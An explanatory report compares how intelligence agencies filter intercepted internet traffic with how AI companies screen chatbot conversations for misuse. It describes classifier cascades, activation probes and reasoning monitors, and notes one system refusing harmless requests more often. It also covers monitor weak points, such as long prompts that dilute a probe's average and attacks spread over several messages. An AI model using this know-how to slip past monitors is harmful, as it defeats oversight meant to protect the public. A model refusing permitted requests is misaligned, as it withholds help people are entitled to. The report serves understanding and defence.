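# Automated screening with human review, in government interception of internet traffic and in AI providers' misuse monitoring

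## What is automated screening with human review?

Automated screening with human review is a method of finding a few important messages in more text than any staff could read. Machines check all of the text and discard most of it, and people read the rest and decide what to do. Intelligence agencies use this method on the internet traffic they intercept. AI chatbot companies use it on their users' conversations to find people who plan violence, develop weapons or otherwise break the company's rules.

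In the simplest form of this surveillance, a computer searches intercepted traffic for messages that use particular words, connections to particular websites and contacts with particular people. It reports these to an investigator and drops the rest. Larger systems use a screening cascade, a series of filters ordered from fastest to slowest, in which each stage passes on only what it flags and people are the last stage. People come last because they need minutes to understand a conversation, while a computer can compare an address with a list in a tiny fraction of a second. Early mistakes are hard to repair, since nobody at a later stage will look at a message that the first filter dropped.

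### Too much text, and little of it dangerous

By mid-2025 people were sending OpenAI's ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At ten seconds per message, reading them all would take nearly 870,000 people working eight hours a day, with no days off. The number of messages has probably grown since. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and 1.2 billion by November 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) attributes the later figure to Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product.

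Most of this is ordinary. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. These topics do not rule out harm, since a question about poisons also counts as seeking information.

Referrals, which are a company's decisions to report a user to the police or another authority, give a better sense of how little reaches the end of the cascade. OpenAI says it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company published no breakdown of the number, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, complains that there is no baseline to compare it with. Message volume provides a rough one. Even at the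 message rate of mid-2025, ChatGPT would have received about 230 billion messages in those three months, so OpenAI made about one referral per billion messages. One referral may rest on hundreds of messages, and OpenAI may have missed dangerous people, so the ratio indicates how narrow the last stage is but is weak evidence of how rare the danger is.

Agencies have the same problem of volume, and also a technical one. They practise bulk interception, which means collecting all the traffic on a cable or satellite link before singling anyone out. A fibre between two routers carries many people's data mixed together. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), written by a US expert committee, explains that there is almost never a place to tap that carries only the wanted messages, whereas it was once possible to tap the wire to a single telephone. Everything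 that passes the monitoring point therefore has to go through a machine filter, even if only to establish that it is irrelevant.

### Basic terms

Content is the substance of a message, and metadata is data about the message, such as who sent it, to whom, when and from where. In an e-mail, "Meet me at the station at six" is content, and the sender's address and the time of sending are metadata. The boundary is partly a legal convention. For example, the subject line travels alongside the addresses, but the National Research Council classes it as content.

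A selector is a search term for picking out traffic. It can be a word or phrase, such as "sarin", or an identifier, such as a suspected arms dealer's e-mail address. Intelligence staff usually mean an identifier when they say "selector". The address leads to one person and that person's correspondents, while "sarin" brings in chemists, students and journalists as well as anyone who wants to make it.

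To monitor for misuse, an AI provider screens its inference log, a record of users' requests, the model's answers and the associated account data. Inference means running a trained model. One entry might contain an account number, a time, the question "How do I descale a kettle?" and the chatbot's reply.

A classifier is a trained model that scores a text for how likely it is to belong to a category, such as weapons advice. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes one that sorts ChatGPT messages into 53 categories of use. That classifier is used for statistics, but a classifier for misuse works on the same principle. The provider chooses a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. A probe is a classifier that takes very little computation and reads an AI model's internal activity instead of its text. It might detect a pattern that tends to occur when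 the model is dealing with explosives. A reasoning monitor is a language model that reads flagged material in context and assesses whether it breaks a policy. It can, for example, distinguish a scene in a thriller from an actual plan.

In this report, the people at the end of the cascade are called analysts if they work for an intelligence agency and reviewers if they work for an AI company.

Four measures describe how well a filter performs. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 messages, 10 of which ask for help with a weapon, and it flags 50 messages, including 8 of those 10.

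| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of all traffic that is truly of the kind sought | 10 of 10,000, or 0.1% |
| Recall | The share of the items sought that the filter flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | The share of innocent items that the filter flags | 42 of 9,990, or about 0.4% |
| Precision | The share of flagged items that are truly of the kind sought | 8 of 50, or 16% |

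People often confuse the last two. This filter leaves more than 99% of innocent messages alone, but most of its flags are still wrong because innocent messages far outnumber the rest. Lowering the threshold would probably catch one or both of the messages it missed, but would also cause more false alarms. In practice, precision is far easier to measure than recall, because reviewers discover mistaken flags by reading the flagged messages, but nobody reads the messages that the filter let through.

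### An e-mail and a chatbot request

Suppose an agency suspects a chemicals dealer abroad of supplying a weapons programme, and has the dealer's e-mail address. A purchasing clerk unknown to the agency writes to the dealer, "Can you send the twelve drums before the 14th, and leave our name off the paperwork?"

The e-mail crosses a cable that the agency taps. A computer compares the addresses on each passing message with a list of selectors, finds the dealer's address on the list, and keeps a copy of the e-mail. Neither the computer nor a person has assessed what the clerk wrote yet. The filter would have dropped the same message if the clerk had sent it to someone whose address wasn't on the list.

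The dealer gets several hundred messages a week, too many for the agency to read, so it runs a second filter to find messages that come from a new correspondent, mention a shipment, and give a delivery date this month. Fifteen messages meet all three conditions, including the clerk's. The computer has now checked content as well as metadata, but only for features that somebody specified in advance.

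Then an analyst reads the e-mail. She can look up the clerk's firm and compare the message with older ones. If she finds that the firm sells swimming-pool supplies and wants to hide its source from a competitor, she drops the matter. But if the firm has no premises and no customers, she writes a report and asks for the clerk's address to be added to the list of selectors. The European Court of Human Rights described much the same order in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, its 2021 judgment on British interception. Collection is followed by a mostly automated search with selectors, and an analyst examines material only after that search.

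Suppose a chatbot user asks which common pesticide is most dangerous in a closed room. Based only on the question and the answer, a classifier scores the exchange at 0.93 for advice on poisons, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is above the company's threshold of 0.8, so the system flags the exchange.

A reasoning monitor then checks the whole conversation. If the user had been describing a greenhouse, a new sprayer and a headache, the monitor would probably clear the flag. If the user had instead spent an hour complaining about a flatmate and then asked whether the smell would be noticeable, the monitor would pass the case on.

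A reviewer sees the conversation and the account's earlier activity, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case to a more senior colleague. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes roughly this job for its human reviewers, and explains that automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The company investigates a limited number of cases more deeply and notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others.

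The e-mail was flagged because of who received it, and the chatbot request because of what it said, though nobody had previously suspected the user. An agency copies traffic between strangers and has to work out who they are, whereas a chatbot company takes part in the conversation. Its model must process the request to answer it, and the log already contains the account details.

### Finding suspects, following suspects and enforcing rules

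Screening can serve three purposes, which discussions of it tend to conflate. An organisation may want to find unknown suspects, in which case it searches the traffic for people who might be dangerous. It may want to follow people it already suspects, in which case it looks for their messages. Or it may want to enforce the rules of a service, in which case it needs no suspect and checks every customer's activity against a list of forbidden uses.

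Bulk interception is used mainly to discover unknown threats. According to the British government's *Factsheet Bulk Interception*, a bulk warrant, unlike a targeted one, does not have to name a person or a place because its aim is to discover threats that the agencies could not otherwise identify. The judges in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* wrote that targeted interception is mostly a tool for investigating crime, while bulk interception is used, "perhaps even predominantly", for foreign intelligence and for identifying new threats from known and unknown actors.

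In daily work, though, analysts often search for unknown people by starting with someone they already know about. According to the National Research Council, a counterterrorism analyst generally starts from a "seed", an identifier that earlier intelligence has linked to a possible threat, and looks for the people in contact with it. The search that found the clerk used the chemicals dealer as its seed.

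AI providers mainly enforce their own rules, and most of OpenAI's enforcement actions, including bans for violence, involve only the company and the user. But this enforcement sometimes serves the other purposes too. When OpenAI bans someone, it also tries to find that person's other accounts and stop new ones, which amounts to following a known suspect. Policing its product also sometimes leads it to people it was not looking for, which is close to what an intelligence agency does. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into some AI-generated social media posts led investigators to a much broader operation, a supposed expert community based in Israel whose website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts behind it.

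The purposes need to be kept separate because a flag can be right for one and wrong for another. A novelist who gets working bomb instructions from a chatbot has broken the rules but threatens nobody. A man who intends to attack a former colleague may ask only about bus times and an office's opening hours, which no rule forbids. Reviewers can decide on a ban by judging the text, but to decide on a referral they must judge what the person will do offline, and the text may be poor evidence of that. OpenAI says its criteria for referral have to be flexible because a user may never mention the target, means or time of an attack.

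### Where the two systems can be compared

How useful government interception is as a model for AI providers' misuse monitoring depends largely on false alarms, evasion and privacy limits. Both systems look for something rare, so both are likely to produce many mistaken flags, but the mistakes affect people differently. The pool-supply clerk will probably never learn that an analyst read the e-mail, while a chatbot user whom a reviewer bans by mistake finds out at once and, at OpenAI, can appeal.

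People evade the two kinds of screening differently because the filters work differently. A suspect can defeat an interception selector by changing an address or agreeing on a code word. An AI provider's classifier responds to more than fixed words, so rewording a request is a less reliable way to evade it, but a user who dislikes the screening can ask another company's chatbot or run a freely downloadable model at home.

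The oldest privacy dispute is over when the intrusion begins. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to private life applies from the moment of interception, though only weakly at first, and that the interference grows with each later stage. The British government had argued that the only meaningful interference came when someone's communications were selected for examination. The ruling bound a state that was copying other people's messages, whereas a chatbot company screens messages that its customers sent to it, under terms of service that it wrote.

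## How do intelligence agencies narrow intercepted traffic to what an analyst reads?

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), had to explain its filters to the Federal Constitutional Court after several complainants challenged its power to search international traffic for signs of cyberattacks. The court's *Order of 8 October 2024* (2024) describes each step between the cable and the analyst. The judges found the power unconstitutional in its existing form, but let the BND keep using it until the end of 2026 at the latest while parliament rewrites the law.

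American and British agencies narrow intercepted traffic in different ways. Much depends on whether their computers search for the address of someone the agency already knows about, or for words and other features that might appear in a stranger's message.

### The German procedure

The power covers traffic between a person in Germany and a person in another country. A separate law covers messages between foreigners abroad, and the BND generally may not intercept messages within Germany. All of them can travel through the same cables, so much of the BND's filtering consists of discarding traffic it is not allowed to keep.

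The BND starts narrowing traffic before it intercepts any, when it applies to the Federal Ministry of the Interior for a surveillance order. In the application, it has to name the region it wants to learn about, the cables or satellite links it wants to tap and the search terms it intends to use. An order lasts at most three months, and the BND cannot act on it until an independent committee has agreed. Since the order lists the search terms, an analyst who wants to add a better one during that period presumably has to get permission again.

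Each search term has to suit the danger that the order concerns. For cyberattacks, it might be a fragment of malicious code or the address of a server that hackers control. The law also bars the BND from using a term that singles out a particular subscriber's line, unless the line is abroad and the BND can rule out that a German owns or regularly uses it. The BND could search for a foreign hacker's telephone number, but not for the number of an accomplice in Dresden. It would find the accomplice's messages only if they went to the hacker or contained another term on the list.

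The order also sets the share of each route that the BND may intercept, up to 20% of the route's capacity. Because the limit is based on capacity, the BND may take more than 20% of the actual traffic when a cable isn't full. If a cable could carry 10 terabits a second but is carrying only 4, the BND may take 2, which is half of the traffic.

The BND can pick up satellite traffic with its own equipment. For cables, the normal case today, it depends on the companies that operate them, which must by law divert traffic to the BND or allow its diversion. Tens of thousands of packets, the small pieces into which networks split data, travel along one route at the same time. The BND's computers first sort them by type, such as video streams, web browsing and messages.

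Next they remove domestic traffic. A filter called DAFIS looks for formal signs that both ends of a communication are German, such as the telephone code +49, a web domain ending in .de or a German IP address (the number that identifies a device on the internet). It also checks identifiers against the "Article 10 list", named after the article of the constitution that protects private communication. The list contains identifiers that the BND knows belong to Germans or to people in Germany. It helps in cases such as a Berlin lawyer with an American e-mail account, whose address looks foreign because it ends in .com. A second check looks for further hints in the metadata, but the government did not tell the court what these are.

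The government says these checks remove 96% to 98% of domestic traffic. This figure is the filter's recall for domestic messages, and it is as hard to check as any other recall figure. The Federal Constitutional Court noted that nobody knows how many errors the whole filtering process makes. Those errors could include international messages that the filter wrongly deletes.

The computers then compare the remaining traffic with the search terms in the order. They store the matches and delete the rest immediately. No BND employee has read anything up to this point, and a match means only that a term appears in the traffic.

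Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 million e-mails arrive in a day, 6 million of them domestic, and the domestic filter removes 97% of those. That leaves 180,000 domestic e-mails and 4 million international ones. If one in 10,000 contains a search term, the BND stores 418 matches, including about 18 domestic e-mails that it should not have. The domestic filter cuts the traffic by a little more than half, and the search terms cut the remainder by a factor of 10,000. A badly chosen term can therefore add far more to the analysts' workload than a mediocre domestic filter.

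People check whether each match is relevant to intelligence, and in past years few were. They delete the irrelevant messages, any domestic messages that slipped through, and anything from what German law calls the core of private life, meaning a person's most intimate thoughts and relationships. When they keep personal data, they have to check at least every six months whether the BND still needs it. A staff member with a judge's qualifications supervises the deletion of data it does not need.

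### Choosing the accounts first

American agencies do more of the narrowing before they collect anything. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets them obtain the communications of foreigners outside the United States from companies that carry or store them. The National Security Agency (NSA) or the FBI starts by "tasking" a selector, which means putting it on the list for collection. Under this programme, a selector is always a means of communication that the target uses, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). A word such as "sarin" would not qualify. Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, wrote the report, and the board had too few members to vote on it.

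Before tasking an address, an analyst has to conclude that all its known users are foreigners abroad. The analyst also has to explain in writing why the target is likely to have information in one of the four categories that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved for collection: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking. Department of Justice lawyers later review each of the NSA's tasking decisions. Somebody has therefore judged each account before its messages arrive, whereas the BND's staff can judge a stranger only once a search term matches.

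The programme is still large. ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates American intelligence, estimates that the programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023. The new category for drug trafficking, which the court approved in April 2025, may explain some of the increase. These figures are only a rough guide to how many people the agencies are following. ODNI counts two addresses as two targets until it learns that one person uses both, which inflates the total, but it can also count a whole group or organisation as one target.

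Analysts seem to follow the rules for choosing targets closely. PCLOB reports that the NSA's compliance rate was at least 99.82% between June 2021 and November 2024. Officials calculate the rate by comparing the number of incidents, such as tasking the wrong account or stopping too late, with the average number of selectors in use. The rate doesn't measure how many of the collected messages are worth reading, and an address that passes every check can still bring in little except family news.

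Analysts narrow the material further by searching the stored messages, which collects nothing new. According to ODNI, a query can use a name, an e-mail address, a telephone number or a company, alone or in combination, and sometimes within a range of dates. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make it likely the query will find some, and design the query so that it doesn't return a lot of other material. Even a query without results can be useful, for instance if it shows that a traveller merely has a similar name to a known terrorist.

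In 2023, the FBI ran a query on an American who had just come to its attention and who had researched particular infrastructure sites in the United States. It ran further queries as he moved between communications platforms, and it disrupted what may have been an imminent attack less than a month after first identifying him. According to PCLOB, the queries provided important intelligence for the investigation. The case shows how a search for one person can produce the terms for the next search, although the public account is too short to establish whether the FBI would have stopped him without the queries.

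Information from Section 702 contributed to 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025, and to 24% of the NSA's intelligence reports. These figures indicate how much the government relies on the programme, but not how many messages analysts had to read to write the reports.

Congress nevertheless let the law expire on 12 June 2026 and had not renewed it by early December. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a push to revive it through the annual defence bill, and according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the matter was still unsettled on 18 November. Collection continues under the latest year-long certifications, which the surveillance court approved on 17 March 2026. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants tighter limits on the programme, these remain valid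 until March 2027 even without the law.

After that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government would generally need a separate court order for each target and would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Such orders covered 606 targets in 2025, compared with almost 350,000 under Section 702. The court seems unlikely to be able to review anything like the larger number one by one, so the agencies would probably have to drop most of their targets or collect information on them another way.

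### Messages "about" a target

Under Section 702, the agencies collect in two places. In downstream collection, formerly called PRISM, a company such as an e-mail provider hands over the messages to and from a tasked account. In upstream collection, the telecommunications companies that run the internet's main cables help the NSA pick messages out of passing traffic. According to the oversight board's 2014 report, one filter drops traffic that appears to be domestic, and the next keeps whatever contains a tasked selector, an order much like the BND's.

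For years the second filter looked for the selector anywhere, including in the body of a message. Suppose a haulier writes to his brother, "Send the invoice to the dealer," and pastes in the e-mail address of the chemicals dealer from the earlier example. The dealer neither sent nor received this message, but the NSA would have kept it because it contained a tasked address. The agencies call this "abouts" collection. It could reveal people who knew a target without being in direct contact, but it could also bring in the correspondence of two people whom nobody suspected of anything.

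Bundled messages made this worse. When someone opens an e-mail inbox, the network may carry a list of messages as a single bundle. If one of them contained a tasked selector, the NSA could collect the whole bundle, including messages between Americans. After the surveillance court examined the problem in 2011, the NSA barred its analysts from searching the upstream data for Americans' identifiers.

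In 2016 the government told the court that analysts had broken the rule much more often than it had previously disclosed. In April 2017 the NSA announced that it would stop collecting messages that were merely about a target and would delete most of the internet communications it had already collected upstream. It acknowledged that its equipment could not remove all such messages without also losing some that were to or from targets. According to PCLOB, Congress restricted the practice in 2018 and banned it in 2024, and the NSA has not resumed it.

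The episode shows that a selector's precision depends on both what it is and where the computer looks for it. Searching address lines for the dealer's e-mail address finds the dealer's correspondence, but searching the body of messages for it works much like searching for a topic word, because anyone can write the address in a message. The American ban ended the use of identifiers to search message bodies and left only the more precise search of address lines.

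Whether upstream collection is bulk interception depends partly on the definition. The oversight board concluded in both 2014 and 2023 that Section 702 is not a bulk programme, because the government chooses each target individually. This fairly describes what the NSA keeps, but a machine still has to inspect other people's traffic on the cable to find the target's. The board's conclusion is therefore less reassuring to anyone who thinks the intrusion begins with that inspection.

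### GCHQ's two processes

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, can also begin with a known person. According to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), a warrant for targeted interception names a person or a set of premises and lists the selectors to use. A communications company then intercepts only the traffic that matches them and passes it on almost live, so the company does most of the filtering before an agency receives anything. At the end of 2013, Britain's nine authorised bodies, which included police forces and intelligence agencies, had 1,649 such warrants in force.

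This works only if the company cooperates. In 2015 companies based overseas generally did not comply with British warrants, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee, although more and more people in Britain were using their services. This is easier for American agencies because many of the world's most popular services belong to American companies, which those agencies can compel to hand over a foreigner's messages. An agency without this advantage has more reason to intercept traffic from the cables.

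GCHQ has two processes for the traffic it takes from cables. In the first, computers compare the traffic in near real time with a list of "strong selectors", identifiers that each point to a particular user. They keep the communications that match and discard the others. This process resembles upstream collection and requires only one simple check of each message.

GCHQ uses the second process when a single identifier is not enough. It collects some content and metadata before it has selected anyone, then runs complex queries that combine several criteria. Computers cannot run these queries quickly enough on live traffic, so the agency has to store the material for a time. Its staff cannot browse this material freely and see only what the queries return. GCHQ discards other communications as soon as they appear unlikely to be useful.

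Suppose GCHQ knows that a smuggling ring sends instructions from a certain port, in Portuguese, with a list of container numbers attached, but does not know who any of its members are. It can search for messages with all three features, which will return far fewer innocent messages than searching for any one of them. Perhaps one message in 2,000 comes from the port, one in 40 is in Portuguese and one in 5,000 has such a list. If these features were unrelated, only one message in 400 million would have all three by chance. The search will return many more innocent messages than that, because Portuguese-speaking shipping clerks at the port routinely send container lists.

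Each added criterion also makes the query more likely to miss a relevant message. If a smuggler writes in English one day, the query misses the message even though it meets the other two criteria. An agency that combines criteria gives up some recall for better precision.

Complex queries are a major part of the screening, alongside the list of strong selectors. The Intelligence and Security Committee concluded, from examples that GCHQ provided and other evidence, that the agency used bulk interception primarily to find patterns or characteristics in online communications that indicated a threat. Sometimes GCHQ already knew the people involved and learned something new about them, such as another member of their network or another selector to target. In other cases it found people or plots it had not known about, but the choice of examples and the secrecy around them make it hard to say how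 often this happens.

### When words are worth using

Filtering by an identifier saves analysts a lot of time because, if the dealer's address is correct, every message it selects is the dealer's correspondence. Two people may share an account, or an analyst may have attributed it to the wrong person, but someone can investigate and correct these mistakes. Most of the dealer's messages will still be about ordinary business, which is why the earlier example has a second filter.

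Searching for a topic word makes analysts' work harder. If a cable carried a billion messages a day and one innocent message in a million contained the word "sarin", the search would return 1,000 innocent matches every day. The agency would also have to search for the word in every relevant language, and it can search only text that it can read. End-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, hides the content from the service provider, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that account details and connection records remain.

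Search terms based on content vary widely in precision. A long fragment of malicious code may be almost as precise as an address, because hardly anyone except hackers, their victims and security researchers will ever transmit it. A term's precision depends largely on how often innocent people send it, so an agency can get good results from a rare string of characters or a combination of common features, even though a single common word would return too much traffic to review.

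Agencies therefore rely on identifiers where they can, and search for words when they have no identifiers or may not use the ones they have. For example, even if the BND knows the telephone number of the hacker's accomplice in Dresden, this power does not allow it to search for that number. It can pick out the accomplice's international traffic under this power only if that traffic contains something else on the list. More often, the agency does not know whom it is looking for, and has to search using a description of the smugglers' messages until one of them supplies an address.

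## How do AI companies narrow logged conversations to what a reviewer reads?

AI companies rarely start with an identifier like the chemicals dealer's e-mail address. They don't already know of most of the people who will misuse their chatbots, so they have to recognise them mainly by what they ask for. Searching for topic words flags as many innocent people in chatbot conversations as it does in intercepted internet traffic. But AI companies can also check messages with language models, which take account of meaning, and can afford to do so if a much cheaper filter runs first.

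OpenAI said on 28 April 2026 that it uses automated tools to flag conversations for its reviewers, including blocklists, hash matching, classifiers and reasoning models.

### Lists, hashes and language models

A blocklist most closely resembles an agency's list of search terms. A computer compares each message with a list of items, such as words or web addresses, and flags any match. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), some of the company's lists come from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet. Companies probably still use fixed lists because they take little computing power and because a few items, such as the address of a known abuse site, have almost no innocent use.

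Hash matching checks files against a set of known ones. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. The same image always produces the same code, so a company can recognise a known image without anyone looking at it again. Hashes designed for images can still match after some resizing and compression. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes using known images from the company's own child safety team and from a library vetted by Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection software.

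A hash match is about as reliable as a match on the dealer's address, but it can only find images that someone has already identified. OpenAI uses a classifier from Thorn to detect new images, and its experts review material only after a classifier has flagged it.

A keyword list is not enough to screen ordinary language. A search for "kill" would flag people asking a chatbot how to kill weeds, a frozen computer program or time at an airport. Classifiers and reasoning models can tell these uses apart, but a reasoning model is much slower and more expensive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how online platforms detect abuse, explains that platforms therefore tend to save large models for grey areas that smaller ones handle badly, such as sarcasm and complex harassment.

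Reviewers also get cases from people's reports. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, invites users and outsiders to report violations. Reports help with public material, such as the custom chatbots in OpenAI's store. A private chat usually has no third person to report a violation, so the company depends much more on its automated tools there.

### What the reviewers do

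Suppose a classifier flags a user's message that says, "I'm going to kill him when he gets home." A reviewer opens the conversation, sees that the user's brother has eaten a birthday cake, and can dismiss the flag in seconds. If the user had spent the previous week asking about the brother's working hours and how far a gunshot carries, the same message would suggest a real threat.

Reviewers at OpenAI work in secure systems with limited access to user information. They have to decide whether the activity breaks the rules and whether it suggests that the user may commit violence. The earlier examples of the novelist and the former colleague show that these are separate questions. Reviewers can dismiss a flag, give it a low priority, ban the user or pass the case on.

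OpenAI can also warn a user, stop them from sharing particular content or limit their access to a product. It promises to reverse the action if the user appeals successfully.

Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI's April account doesn't list these criteria. Presumably investigators use them to ask the same questions about every case, which matters when they have just read something alarming. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases, and a small number end with a report to the police.

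It is less clear how many flags a person sees. The April description suggests that trained staff assess every flagged account or conversation. The policy page that OpenAI updated a week later says only that its team "may review flagged content". The second is probably more accurate, at least for weapons and hacking, where automated systems make most of the decisions.

### Blocking an answer automatically

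In July 2026 OpenAI described its automated screening for biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks in the system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report that accompanied the model. A fast classifier first checks only whether a message relates to biology or computer security, so a baker's question about yeast might well go on to the next stage. A reasoning monitor then decides which category of threat the model's response falls into, if any, and blocks the response if that category is high-risk.

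For the riskier uses, OpenAI added a check that runs while the model is writing. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity for patterns that suggest it is about to produce something harmful. When they detect one, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes or ends it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a stronger model that the company released in September.

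OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 monitor on deliberately hard examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic ones. For biology, recall was 87.7% from the prompt alone, 89.7% from the model's output alone, and 94.8% from both. For cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the output raised recall only from 79.8% to 80.6%. A dangerous request for code may look innocent in both the prompt and the output, because people defending computer systems ask for much the same code as attackers.

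These figures measure only recall, so a monitor that blocked every answer would score 100%. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological misuse, measured both kinds of error by sending each model a set of risky requests and a set of harmless ones. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the most capable version of GPT-5.6 refused 66% of the risky requests and answered 99% of the harmless ones. In a later test, the GPT-6 Astra system refused 82.9% of the risky requests but answered only 95.3% of the harmless ones, which means it turned away harmless requests nearly five times as often. Both tests count the model's own refusals as well as those by the filters, so they don't measure the monitor alone.

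A blocked answer does not necessarily lead to human review. OpenAI tracks each account, and an account that reaches a certain level of risk may get a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", a manual one. For weapons and hacking, a reviewer is therefore likely to receive an account with a history of attempts. This fits OpenAI's greater concern about someone getting help repeatedly than about one dangerous answer getting through, because the company expects that a person trying to make a biological weapon would need a lot of troubleshooting.

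### How a probe works

The cheapest of these filters exploits work that the model has already done. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into long lists of numbers called activations. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x values are the activations. The weights w and the constant b come from training on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score z into a probability.

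A probe needs hardly any extra computing because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a mid-sized Google model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had to solve two problems before a probe could assess an unfinished answer. A single odd token can produce a high score, so they averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. The training labels also apply to whole conversations, but a conversation that ends with nerve gas may begin with an innocent chemistry question. They therefore gave most weight in training to the passages that the probe scored as most likely harmful, so it isn't penalized for rating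 an innocent opening as harmless.

Anthropic's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of real conversations, so Anthropic needed a system that used less computing. Cunningham and colleagues compared a later version of that design with three alternatives, all aimed at misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

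| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Coded language is easier to recognise when a classifier reads the answer alongside the prompt, but this requires running a larger classifier on every answer as the model writes it. The two cascades keep that advantage while running the larger classifier on only part of the traffic. In December 2025, Anthropic tested the probe version on real requests to one of its models, without affecting users. Out of every million requests, the probe would have passed about 55,000 to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused about 500.

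The saving in computing is much more impressive than the change in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the drop in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the later version of the old design already refused only 0.073% of requests, and two of the alternatives refused fewer than the final system. Some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, so none of these percentages is exactly a false-positive rate.

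The final system combines the scores of the probe and the larger classifier, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The combination is more accurate than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. This may be because the probe uses the answering model's internal activity, while the classifier uses the text.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Programmers may paste a whole codebase into Gemini, Google's AI model, and a request for help with a cyberattack might occupy one line of it. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on prompts of around 900,000 tokens. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks, because the harmless code outweighed the harmful line in the average.

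Their preferred probe instead scores a prompt by its worst passage, calculating a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and using the highest. It missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts, even though it was trained only on short ones. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

The researchers compared the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to act as a classifier. Both missed 8.6% of short attack requests. The probe wrongly flagged fewer innocent security questions than Flash (6.7% compared with 14.1%) but more ordinary programming requests (0.7% compared with 0.3%). It missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several messages, while Flash missed 13.5%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

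Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. Flash classifies only the prompts in between. When Flash classified about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error score than either filter alone. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of beating Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The margins of error were wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

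The best choice of probe and thresholds may also depend on how one weighs false alarms against missed attacks. The researchers gave a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times the weight of a missed attack because they wanted the filter to leave ordinary users alone. Google has nevertheless used the findings to put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini.

### What a cascade costs

A simple formula explains most of these savings. Suppose a cascade consists of a probe, a text classifier and a person. If c is the cost of checking one item at a given stage, and p is the share of items that the stage passes on, then

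average cost per conversation = c₁ + p₁·c₂ + p₁·p₂·c₃

The probe runs on every conversation, the classifier runs only on the share p₁ that the probe passes on, and a person reads only the share p₁ times p₂ that the classifier then passes on.

The first two terms roughly reproduce Anthropic's results. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, and the small classifier uses about a third of a unit and passes on about 10% of requests, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units per request. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% lowers the average to about 0.055 units. This nearly eightfold reduction matches what Cunningham and colleagues report.

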